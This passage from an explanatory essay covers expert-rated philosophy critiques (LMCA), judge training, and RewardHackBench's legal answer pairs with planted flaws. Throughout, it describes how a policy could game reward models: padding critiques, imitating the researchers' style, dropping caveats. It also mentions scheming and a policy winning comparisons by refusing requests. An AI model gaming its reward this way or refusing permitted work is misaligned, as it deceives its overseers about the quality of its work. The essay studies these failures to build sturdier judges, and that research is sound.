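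Padding is harder to deal with. Under the rubric, adding many wrong arguments to a critique that makes one correct argument generally doesn't change its product of strength and centrality. A policy trained to raise that product could list every objection it could generate, much as the medical policy listed everything that might earn credit under a rubric. The penalty comes from the adjustment to the overall score, which might give a perfect refutation 0.5 instead of 1 if it is buried in an unclear, rambling critique full of errors.

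### Two objections to the same argument

Many philosophers hold that purely descriptive premises cannot establish a moral conclusion. One position in LMCA presents a supposed counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises appear to be descriptive, since one reports a belief and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

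Two of the critiques begin with the same sentence, which grants that the argument is valid but denies that it derives an "ought" from an "is". They give different reasons for this. In one, the reason is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word does appear in the premise, but only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the premise can be true whatever Bertie ought to do.

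According to the other critique, the "ought" is in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise must imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

All three raters gave both critiques the maximum score for centrality, and no clarity score was below 0.9. The large differences are in strength and correctness, so the two critiques are nearly a matched pair, although the better one is more than three times as long.

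Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness. Its explanation covers every rubric item in order and describes the first premise as grammatically descriptive, but still treats the "ought" inside the belief as ruining the argument. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. A policy trained on such scores could earn a high reward by pointing out the word "ought".

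### How the researchers collected the ratings

The September 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. The researchers adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and language models wrote most of the text of 68. Most of the rest were the researchers' own or came from existing datasets.

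Language models also wrote 478 of the critiques, about half. The researchers generated a large number and had their best language-model judges rate them all. They kept critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. They then made the final selection by hand, for variety, suitability and interest. This process efficiently finds cases that current judges get wrong, but it also makes the model-written critiques unrepresentative of what models write.

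The experts rated each critique without seeing its source, except for some early ratings when the source was visible. They spent 5 to 15 minutes on average on a short position and its critique. By comparison, the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage.

When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the case. An expert who had overlooked something, such as a possible reading of the position, could add a new rating with an explanation. The first rating stayed in the dataset, so users can see how much the discussion changed the ratings. Emery Cooper, who did most of the rating, also rechecked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest language-model judges. This can catch her mistakes, except where the judges made the same ones.

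### Signs of authorship

In LMCA, model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are nearly always strong. Hiding the source from raters did not remove this confound between authorship and quality. Raters could often tell from the text that a language model had written a critique, and even a rater who ignored authorship would have given the model-written critiques lower scores on average.

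If a reward model learned to recognise the writer, a policy could exploit it by writing long critiques in the researchers' style. The problem would come from the choice of critiques in the collection, since the ratings would all be correct.

Untrained judges can have the opposite bias. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes fine-tuning on these ratings, examined critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. Before training, a Qwen model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques but only 10% of the human-written ones. It may have scored fluent prose as if it were good reasoning. But part of the gap may come from how the critiques were selected, because the researchers deliberately kept some model-written critiques that other judges had overrated.

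The collection also has too few positions with both good and bad critiques. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique, and many others had only bad ones. A set of only worthless critiques provides very little information about what makes a critique good, even if the ratings are careful.

### From ratings to preference pairs

Two critiques of the same position make a preference pair if their overall scores differ. The position is the prompt, and the critique with the higher score is the preferred response. A position with n critiques can supply up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four critiques give up to six pairs and a single critique gives none. Because critiques are compared only within a position, differences in how easy positions are to refute don't affect the comparisons. Similarly, a quantity that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss.

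Cooper and colleagues use these pairs to test judges. Their weighted pairwise ranking error assigns a loss to each pair. If the experts scored critique i above critique j, the loss is

- 0 if the model also scores i above j
- (human score of i − human score of j) if the model scores j above i
- half that difference if the model scores them equally.

The error for a position is the average of these losses over its pairs, and the error for the dataset is the average of the position errors. Suppose an expert gives critiques A, B and C scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.8, 0.85 and 0.3.

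| Pair | Difference in human scores | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Correct | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | Correct | 0 |

The error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If the model had given A and B the same score, the loss on that pair would have been 0.2 and the error about 0.07. A model that guessed would lose half of each difference on average, for an error of 0.27.

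The error therefore depends on how far apart the human scores in each pair are, as well as on how many pairs the model gets wrong. In the 2025 paper, which used 856 pairs from 255 positions, random ratings had an error of 0.173. Guessing gives an expected error of half the human difference, so the human scores in a pair must have differed by about 0.35 on average. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, a little under half that of random ratings.

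The weights reflect how much confidence a label deserves. A difference of 0.02 between two human scores could easily be noise, and a model that reverses that pair loses only 0.02. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, however, treats a pair with scores of 0.45 and 0.43 the same as a pair with scores of 1 and 0. A developer who turns these ratings into training pairs therefore has reason to drop pairs with small score differences or give them less weight.

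In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning were not reliably better at judging critiques than the same models without it. Extended reasoning lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. The prompt told all the models to think step by step, however, so even those without extended reasoning did some reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If they are right, training with an answer key may not improve reasoning in other fields.

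Newer models do better. In a small evaluation reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave a rating immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues compared raters using a second measure, which covers all seven ratings. It is a weighted average of the absolute differences between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score and the largest part of the rest on the product of strength and centrality. A value of 0 means identical ratings. When a human rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, the measure includes only clarity and the overall score.

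The experts disagreed considerably, but less with one another than GPT-5, the best model at the time, disagreed with Cooper. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters, who shared 127 and 103 critiques with Cooper, differed from her by 0.159 and 0.151, and GPT-5's ratings were further from hers on both sets.

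The researchers then ran a more intensive test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, and two others rated 43 and 23. Everyone first worked without seeing the others' ratings. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They agreed that they would change a rating only in response to a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

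| Ratings | Average difference from the final group average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The ratings after discussion somewhat overstate how much the experts agree. People who talk for eight hours tend to converge even when they try not to defer to one another, and each expert's final scores are part of the average. The first ratings are better evidence because the experts made them independently, and they were already closer to the final average than GPT-5's ratings were.

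Rechecking ratings also helped. Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, she rechecked most of her own, which reduced the difference to 0.077. She could consult the ratings of the best language-model judges while she did this, but they seemed to add little to the benefit of rechecking. A project without time for eight hours of meetings could at least have each rater return to the same critique later.

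Most large early disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Raters debated the main point of one position, a blog post by Oesterheld himself. Some disagreements about correctness were trivial, because raters had estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters, though three remained larger. The 0.3 threshold is lenient, since the average critique in the dataset scores only a little over 0.3.

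In one of them, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. It compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs just after birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

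The third position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters' scores for the critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Under the rubric, a critique deserves little credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account, and the raters disagreed about whether this was such a point.

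### What the agreement supports

On at least one critique, raters who held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct still largely agreed on its strength. This is the most direct evidence that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. But Cooper and colleagues did not have the same people rate conclusions, so we can't compare their agreement on the two. They conclude that rating arguments can reduce subjectivity substantially but cannot eliminate it. Some subjectivity certainly remains, because when a position rests entirely on a contested view, such as that God exists, and the critique simply denies it, a rater has to take a side.

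The claim about context also has some support. Many disagreements arose because the text left out something the raters needed. For example, one position says that choosing a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find these views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. Raters had to decide whether to take those objections into account when scoring the critique, which would have been much easier if the position had already discussed them. Nobody has tested this directly by having people rate the same critique with and without the extra context.

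### One person's judgment

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the August 2026 version. A reward model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would therefore mostly reproduce one person's judgment.

Using a single rater ensures that the difference between the ratings of two critiques of a position doesn't just reflect one rater being more lenient than another. The cross-checks also make it unlikely that Cooper's ratings are idiosyncratic, since three other people came much closer to them than GPT-5 did.

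Four of the six raters, including Cooper, are authors of the paper, so their agreement can't show what philosophers with other training would think. Cooper and colleagues say that different raters might have changed their results. They tried to consider what other people would find intuitive, but accept that their own intuitions influenced the scores. Blind ratings of a few hundred critiques by philosophers unconnected to the project would be more informative than another round with the same six raters.

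A single rater's standards can also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses. As they became more familiar with generative AI and recognised its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. The study examined attitudes to AI, not scores under a detailed rubric. But a similar change could have affected Cooper's ratings, because she rated some critiques under earlier versions of the rubric and people can often recognise the model-written ones. If she would rate an old critique more severely today than she did in 2024, a pair that combines an old rating with a new one could have the wrong label.

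### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, into a single score for a model's conceptual reasoning. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other two tests make up 20% each. The researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at Anthropic.

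DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with answers that specialists can verify. Most are about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or in which the model interacts with copies of itself. The benchmark also includes 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the index leaves these out because they have no objectively correct answers.

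According to Epoch AI, the LMCA part of the index now uses the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. This replaces the ranking error from the 2025 paper. The correlation does not depend on whether a model's ratings are generally high or low. That is useful because in 2025 only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error than a baseline that gave every critique the average score.

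However, the correlation has the disadvantage of comparing critiques of different positions, so a model can score better by noticing that some positions tend to attract better critiques. Recognising the researchers' writing style would also help, as it would with the ranking error.

Human ratings are noisy, so even a model with perfect judgment would not score 100 on LMCA. From the agreement among experts, Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 85. The ceiling for each of the other two tests is about 100, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at

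0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test can do little to distinguish the best models. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027.

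A model at the ceiling would predict these experts' ratings about as well as their noise allows, but it might still be a poor reward model. The critiques in LMCA come from people and from models that nobody had trained to get high scores from the judge being tested. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judges agreed closely with their gold standard on fixed responses, but policies still exploited many of those judges.

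LMCA can also test how well models write critiques, which is closer to how a reward model would be used. For a position that already has three expert-rated critiques, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it after reading the rubric and the three rated examples. Cooper and colleagues report that this produces fairly accurate ratings, though they have not yet added the test to the index. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would need them to stay accurate while the first model learned what the second rates highly.

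### Checking answers against each other

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) checks whether a model's answers to related questions can all be right at once, so it doesn't need an expert to say which answer is right.

Suppose a model says there is a 40% chance that people have free will. Another instance of the same model, which can't see that answer, gives a 50% chance that people have free will and deserve blame for what they freely do. The combined claim can't be more probable than one of its parts:

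P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

At least one of the two answers must therefore be wrong, even though nobody knows whether people have free will. Other ACCoRD constraints apply to preferences. If a model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, its rankings are inconsistent, regardless of how good each option is.

Researchers used this kind of test well before LMCA. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset of short inferences, includes a measure of how often a model that accepts an inference's premises also accepts its conclusion. If a model accepts the premises of 80 inferences and rejects the conclusion in 8 of them, its consistency is 1 − 8/80, or 90%. The calculation depends only on which statements the model accepts, not on whether they are true. *LogiConBench* (2026) cites several recent studies that found contradictions to be common even in simple cases.

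Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people should not trust its reasoning on those questions by default. But consistency is not enough to justify trust, because a committed utilitarian and a committed Kantian could both be perfectly consistent, and at least one of them would be wrong about ethics.

Consistency would also be risky as the only reward in training. A policy that answered "50%" to every question would satisfy both the constraint above and the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. It would fail on a question with three possible answers, exactly one of which must be true, because its probabilities would add up to 150%. But a policy could learn to handle that case too without learning anything about free will.

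Even this method needs some expert work, because a constraint can be faulty. If one claim is supposed to follow from another but does not, a model that reasons correctly will lose points. Language models wrote the nearly 14,000 constraints in ACCoRD, which cover 18 types, and an automated process screened them. The researchers have checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index.

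## Training a judge on those expert ratings

The LMCA ratings can train a judge as well as test one. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, by the same researchers who built the dataset, fine-tunes Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert's overall score for a critique. The researchers hope that such judges can eventually serve as reward models for conceptual questions.

### One digit per critique

Models tested on LMCA normally reason at length before giving a score, and researchers average several attempts because the scores vary. Using this method to compute a reward takes a lot of compute, since a single training run can require more than a million scores. The reasoning also makes the judge hard to train by imitation, because experts would have to write out good reasoning for every critique, and LMCA contains mostly ratings, with few comments.

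The researchers therefore left the reasoning out. Their prompt asks for one digit from 0 to 9, and the model assigns a probability to each digit. The judge's score is the expected digit,

0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 9·p₉

rescaled to the experts' range of 0 to 1. Nothing is sampled, so a critique always gets the same score. The untrained Qwen model lost little by this, with a ranking error of 0.108 for the digit method and 0.100 with reasoning.

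The obvious way to train the judge would be to penalise the distance between the expected digit and the expert's rating. Suppose the expert's rating is 0.5, or 4.5 on the scale of digits. A model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 has an expected digit of exactly 4.5 and pays no penalty, although it has treated a middling critique as either worthless or perfect. To avoid this, the researchers turned each rating r into a bell curve over the ten digits, with a target probability for digit k of

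q_k ∝ exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

and minimised the cross-entropy, −Σ q_k ln p_k. With σ = 1, a width chosen here for illustration, the target for a rating of 4.5 puts 35% on each of 4 and 5 and 13% on each of 3 and 6. A model that matches the target pays 1.42, the lowest possible loss. One that puts 49% on 0, 49% on 9 and spreads the last 2% over the other digits pays 6.0, even though its expected digit is the same.

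The bell curve also allows for noise in the ratings. If the expert's rating corresponds to a 4, training penalises a judge that favours 5 much less than one that favours 9. With a single correct digit as the target, it would penalise both equally.

Training changed only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the original model. It used single ratings rather than preference pairs, so positions with only one critique could contribute. However, a judge can then do better by learning which positions tend to get good critiques, although this does not improve its ranking error. The correlation in the Conceptual Reasoning Index has the same drawback.

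### A few hundred ratings

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained the judge on each training set for three passes. Training reduced the judge's error on unseen critiques in all five splits. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length and had three attempts averaged.

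One of the training sets contained only 343 critiques. Gao and colleagues' small reward models hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs, so the Qwen model can't have learned to assess philosophical arguments from scratch. The researchers conclude that models already have more of this ability than prompting brings out.

Three passes turned out to be too few. In a follow-up on one split, the researchers trained for twelve passes. They used fewer critiques because they set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation.

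| Judge | Training critiques | Error in English | Error in Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 343 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 262 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The judge's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 after three passes to 0.98 after twelve, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Its error on unseen critiques still fell by another 30%, although such a close fit to 262 examples would normally suggest memorisation. Nobody has reported whether the same happens on the other four splits.

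There is probably still room for improvement. In the test where experts rated 52 critiques and then discussed them, Cooper and colleagues found that the experts' first ratings had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final group average. The comparison with 0.053 is rough because the critiques and the reference ratings were different.

### High scores for worthless critiques

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques, which are largely written by models. On one test set, the researchers looked separately at the critiques the expert had scored at 0.1 or below.

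| Writer | Critiques | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages in the fourth column correspond to about 17 and 4 critiques. With so few, the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 34 percentage points. The averages are at least as informative. The untrained judge gave worthless critiques by people an average score of 0.62, so it scored both groups far too high, and authorship accounts for a difference of only 0.1.

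The zeros in the last column are also weaker evidence of improvement than they appear. Scores in LMCA are low on average, so a judge that fits its training ratings loosely may rarely give anything 0.9. The researchers don't report how many good critiques still scored that high. The lower ranking error is better evidence that the judge improved, because lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking.

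But the judge could have improved its ranking of critiques without following any argument. Suppose it originally gave 0.75 to a worthless model-written critique and 0.70 to a good one by a person. Subtracting 0.1 from everything that sounds like a language model would put them in the right order. Since model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, this rule would correct many more pairs than it spoiled, but using it as a reward would train a policy to hide its own style.

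The researchers' filter, which favoured model-written critiques that other judges had overrated, may explain part of the original gap. Suppose the untrained judge overrates 10% of worthless critiques, whoever wrote them. If the filter kept the overrated ones 3.7 times as often as the rest, 29% of the model-written critiques in the collection would be overrated, which is the observed rate. The researchers consider the selection fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool this particular Qwen model. The filter also can explain only the gap before training, not the trained judge's improvement in ranking unseen critiques.

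### Rewriting and translating the critiques

To check whether the judge had learned to recognise wording, the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques and Mandarin translations. On the rewritten critiques, the trained judge kept its advantage and individual scores barely changed. This is good evidence against the simplest style explanation, that the judge memorises phrases language models overuse.

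Rewriting people's critiques hardly changed the untrained judge's scores either, which casts doubt on the common guess that this judge overrated model-written critiques because they were fluent. If it had, equally fluent rewrites of people's critiques should have scored higher than the originals. This assumes that a language model did the rewriting and that the average over all the critiques doesn't hide a shift among the worthless ones.

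The results on the translations were less clear. On two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse in Mandarin than the untrained one. The researchers suggest that they stopped training too early, and after twelve passes the Mandarin error was almost as low as the English. But they ran the longer training on a split where three passes had already helped in Mandarin, so it is still unknown whether it would improve the judge on the two splits where training made it worse.

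Both tests leave many cues unchanged. A rewritten or translated critique keeps roughly its length, the number and order of its objections, and any thought experiment it contains. Length is a particular worry because the researchers' own critiques are both long and strong. Stock complaints also remain, and are just as empty when translated into Mandarin. The LMCA rubric's example of empty text is the remark that a position doesn't engage with "the nuanced complexities of the issue", with no explanation of what those complexities are.

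A judge should mark that remark down, and the remark is also typical of language models, so recognising a model's habits partly overlaps with recognising a bad argument. A cue is a poor basis for reward if a policy can change it without improving the argument. For example, a policy can easily add a thought experiment that has no bearing on the position, and a judge that had only learned that good critiques contain thought experiments would reward the addition.

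*Personalized RewardBench* relies on a similar test. A language model rewrote every response in the benchmark, and reward models still preferred the same ones, so the paper concludes that they don't depend on superficial cues. That holds for vocabulary and syntax, but a rewrite that preserves the content can't rule out cues in the content. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that superficial cues could survive a paraphrase.

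### Good and bad critiques by the same writer

The researchers could, without collecting new ratings, report the ranking error separately for pairs in which a person wrote both critiques, pairs in which a model wrote both, and mixed pairs. If the judge had only learned to mark down model-written text, nearly all of its improvement would be in the mixed pairs. This check would be limited because LMCA contains few good critiques by models, and several different models may have written the rest.

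A new experiment could use the same language model to write both good and bad objections. For each position, an expert would supply one of each in note form, and the model would write up both at the same length and in the same format. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the notes could be that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, and that it is in the first. Experts who didn't know which notes each text came from would then rate the results, in case the model had made a good objection bad or a bad one good.

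If training taught the judge to follow arguments, it should beat the untrained model on these pairs by about as much as it does on LMCA. If the judge learned to penalise a model's style or reward length, it should do no better than the untrained model, because both critiques in a pair would get the same adjustment. Testing the selection explanation would instead require a random sample of worthless model-written critiques, drawn before any judge has rated them. If the untrained model overrated about 10% of those, the filter would account for the whole gap.

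Testing whether training improves the judge would take a modest amount of expert time. Suppose training corrected the judge's ordering of 20% of the pairs and made it wrong on another 10% that it had ordered correctly. About 230 pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At ten minutes per critique, roughly what LMCA's raters need for short ones, rating both critiques in each pair would take less than 80 hours.

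### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The conceptual judge gives only a number, so nobody can inspect its reasons. Judges that write out their reasons can also be checked for shortcuts by examining those reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared such judges' reasons with those of human experts. They took preference pairs whose annotators had explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate, specific points. A judge then listed its five main reasons for choosing a response, and another language model counted how many of the experts' points appeared among them. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one point, so a single vague remark couldn't count as a match for several.

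In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though B omitted a required phrase. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 checked the lengths and found three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and credited B for a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters". A policy could exploit such a judge by writing the heading and ignoring the limit.

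Across the full test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of them. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model feigns good behaviour during training to protect its own goals, but their results don't require such intent. Training that rewards a judge only for its verdict does little to make it check anything harder than the cues that usually predict the right verdict.

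They confirmed this by training two judges. The first, verdict-only judge received a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. For the second, they multiplied that reward by a score for how many of the experts' points the judge found and how near the top of its list it ranked them. Both judges learned to pick the right response about equally often during training. But the share of the experts' points that the verdict-only judge found fell from 25% to 21%, while the second judge's share rose to 37%. The share of the verdict-only judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

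The judge trained on reasons also did better on new pairs, with a 14-billion-parameter version averaging 82.9% over two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for verdict-only training. Wang and colleagues then used a larger version of each judge to train a policy. On Arena-Hard's creative writing requests, the policy trained with the reasons-based judge won 69.1% of its comparisons, and the other won 62.0%. On the harder requests they won 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. A language model decides these comparisons, and Liu and colleagues' policy had won most of its comparisons largely by refusing the requests, so the gain needs support from human readers.

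A more basic limitation is that an expert's explanation is one good set of reasons among several, so a judge loses credit for a valid reason that the expert didn't mention. A judge may also learn to write reasons that don't influence its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge produced verdicts that conflicted with its own reasons.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid the need for expert explanations. They score a justification on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether it is sufficient for the verdict. To test sufficiency, they assume that anything the judge failed to address favors the other response as much as possible. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, and the judge has established only that A leads on accuracy by at least 0.5 on a scale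 from −1 to 1. Even if B leads on style by the maximum of 1, A wins by at least 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, so the verdict holds. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the result would be −0.10, and the justification would be insufficient.

Sun and colleagues used the scores to build preference pairs for training the judge. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both judgments reached the correct verdict, so the preference depended only on the quality of the justification. This makes them close to matched pairs. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the full set scored 76.2% on one benchmark and 52.0% on another, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone.

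Language models do the checking in this system, which is a problem for conceptual questions. Claude Opus 4's defence of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique would fail only the soundness test, and only if the checker noticed the mistake Claude had missed. Consistency between a judge's reasons and its verdict isn't much reassurance either. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages and found that judges could give reasons that consistently supported verdicts people disagreed with. Asking for reasons didn't reliably bring the verdicts closer to people's, and ten of the judges favoured longer responses more often than people did.

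LMCA has few written explanations, but its separate ratings could partly replace them. Researchers could train the judge to predict a critique's correctness as well as its overall score. If the judge gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique a low overall score but full marks for correctness, it is very unlikely that the score was low because the judge found the mistake.

### Using the judge as a reward

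The researchers had not trained a policy against their judge. They describe doing so as the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Some people would prefer that nobody take that step. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI systems from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own. Supporters hope that improving this reasoning will speed up AI safety research.

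Training a policy against this judge would probably lead to reward hacking. In the experiments with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning, as this one does. This judge has also learned to reject only the kinds of worthless critique found in LMCA, and a policy in training would soon produce other kinds.

The evidence is limited even for the familiar kinds. The trained judge gave none of the 58 worthless model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more, but that result is consistent with a true rate of such scores of up to 5%. At a 5% rate, a policy that wrote eight worthless critiques of a position would have a one-in-three chance of at least one scoring that high, and training would then make critiques like it more common.

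Best-of-n sampling would be an easy first test of the judge. A model could write 64 critiques of each position, and experts could compare the one the judge scored highest with one picked at random, without knowing which was which. Selecting the best of 64 shifts the distribution of critiques by only 3.2 nats, much less than a long training run would. If the experts didn't prefer the judge's selections even after such a small shift, the judge would not be ready to train a policy.

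## Legal answers paired with copies that contain one planted flaw

In LMCA, quality correlates with length and authorship, so a judge can learn to rely on those instead of quality. Matched pairs address such confounds. A developer takes a good answer and changes one thing that matters while keeping the length, structure and tone, so favoring polish or word count doesn't help a reward model pick the better answer.

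This method suits legal questions because one phrase can make an answer wrong, and a lawyer can identify that phrase. Suppose a customer slipped on a wet floor in an American shop and asks whether she can sue. A good answer explains that she probably has a negligence claim, that she would have to prove the shop knew or should have known about the spill, and that in most states a court will reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

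One flawed copy adds a citation to *Harlow v. Pinecrest Grocers*, a case invented for this example. Another reverses the burden of proof, so the shop has to prove it didn't know about the spill. A third drops "probably" and "in most states". It reads at least as well as the original, but it misleads a customer in Maryland, where being partly at fault can defeat the whole claim.

### Eight reward models on RewardHackBench

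*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such pairs called RewardHackBench. It has 784 professional pairs from law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York drafted or revised the questions and the good answers, starting from model-written examples and existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw. Three law students, supervised by attorneys, accepted, revised or rejected each pair. The flawed copies average 1.01 times the length of the originals. Another 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older general-purpose benchmark.

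The researchers tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 held-out pairs. The models gave the good answer the higher reward in 67.5% to 84.1% of all pairs, and in 66.1% to 82.7% of the 548 professional pairs. The table shows how often they did so for each kind of professional flaw.

| Flaw in the copy | Average of the eight models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
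| Caveats removed | 60.0% | 21.4%, 77.1% |
| Part of a legal test missing | 62.0% | 45.7%, 78.6% |
| Extra citations that give no support | 70.5% | 46.3%, 95.5% |
| Made-up sources | 76.8% | 33.9%, 98.4% |
| Heavier legal jargon | 78.1% | 60.9%, 87.0% |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 83.8% | 51.4%, 98.6% |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 86.6% | 64.3%, 98.6% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 97.0% | 87.1%, 100% |

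The 21.4% score came from GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters. It scored the good answer above the copy without caveats in 15 of 70 pairs. Guessing would have got about 35 right, so the model was systematically rewarding the removal of caveats. When the copy replaced the answer with disclaimers, the same model scored the good answer higher in 98.6% of pairs. A bias against hedging would produce both results. The other models' results also fit this explanation, since the four models that did best on disclaimers were the four that did worst on missing caveats. A high score on one kind of flaw may therefore come from the same bias that causes failures on another.

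*One Bias After Another* found that reward models also penalize hedging outside law. When the correct answer to a factual or mathematical question began with "I'm not entirely sure", the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging.

Reversed burdens may be easy to catch because the copies keep the original's legal standards and conclusion, so they can contradict themselves. A missing element doesn't create such a contradiction. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers, and all the AI reviewers likewise struggled with errors of omission.

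The row for legal jargon should be read differently because those copies keep the original's legal conclusion and only make the wording heavier. A reward model that prefers one favors worse prose but hasn't missed a legal mistake.

### What a policy would probably learn

A policy trained on legal questions against GRM-Llama-3.2 would probably learn to leave out caveats. In training, the reward model compares several responses to the same prompt, and when they are about equally good on the law, a small bonus for sounding certain can decide which one the training reinforces. Dropping a "probably" is also easy, so the policy will already do it occasionally. The policy would be much less likely to learn to reverse the burden of proof, because the reward models nearly always penalise that error.

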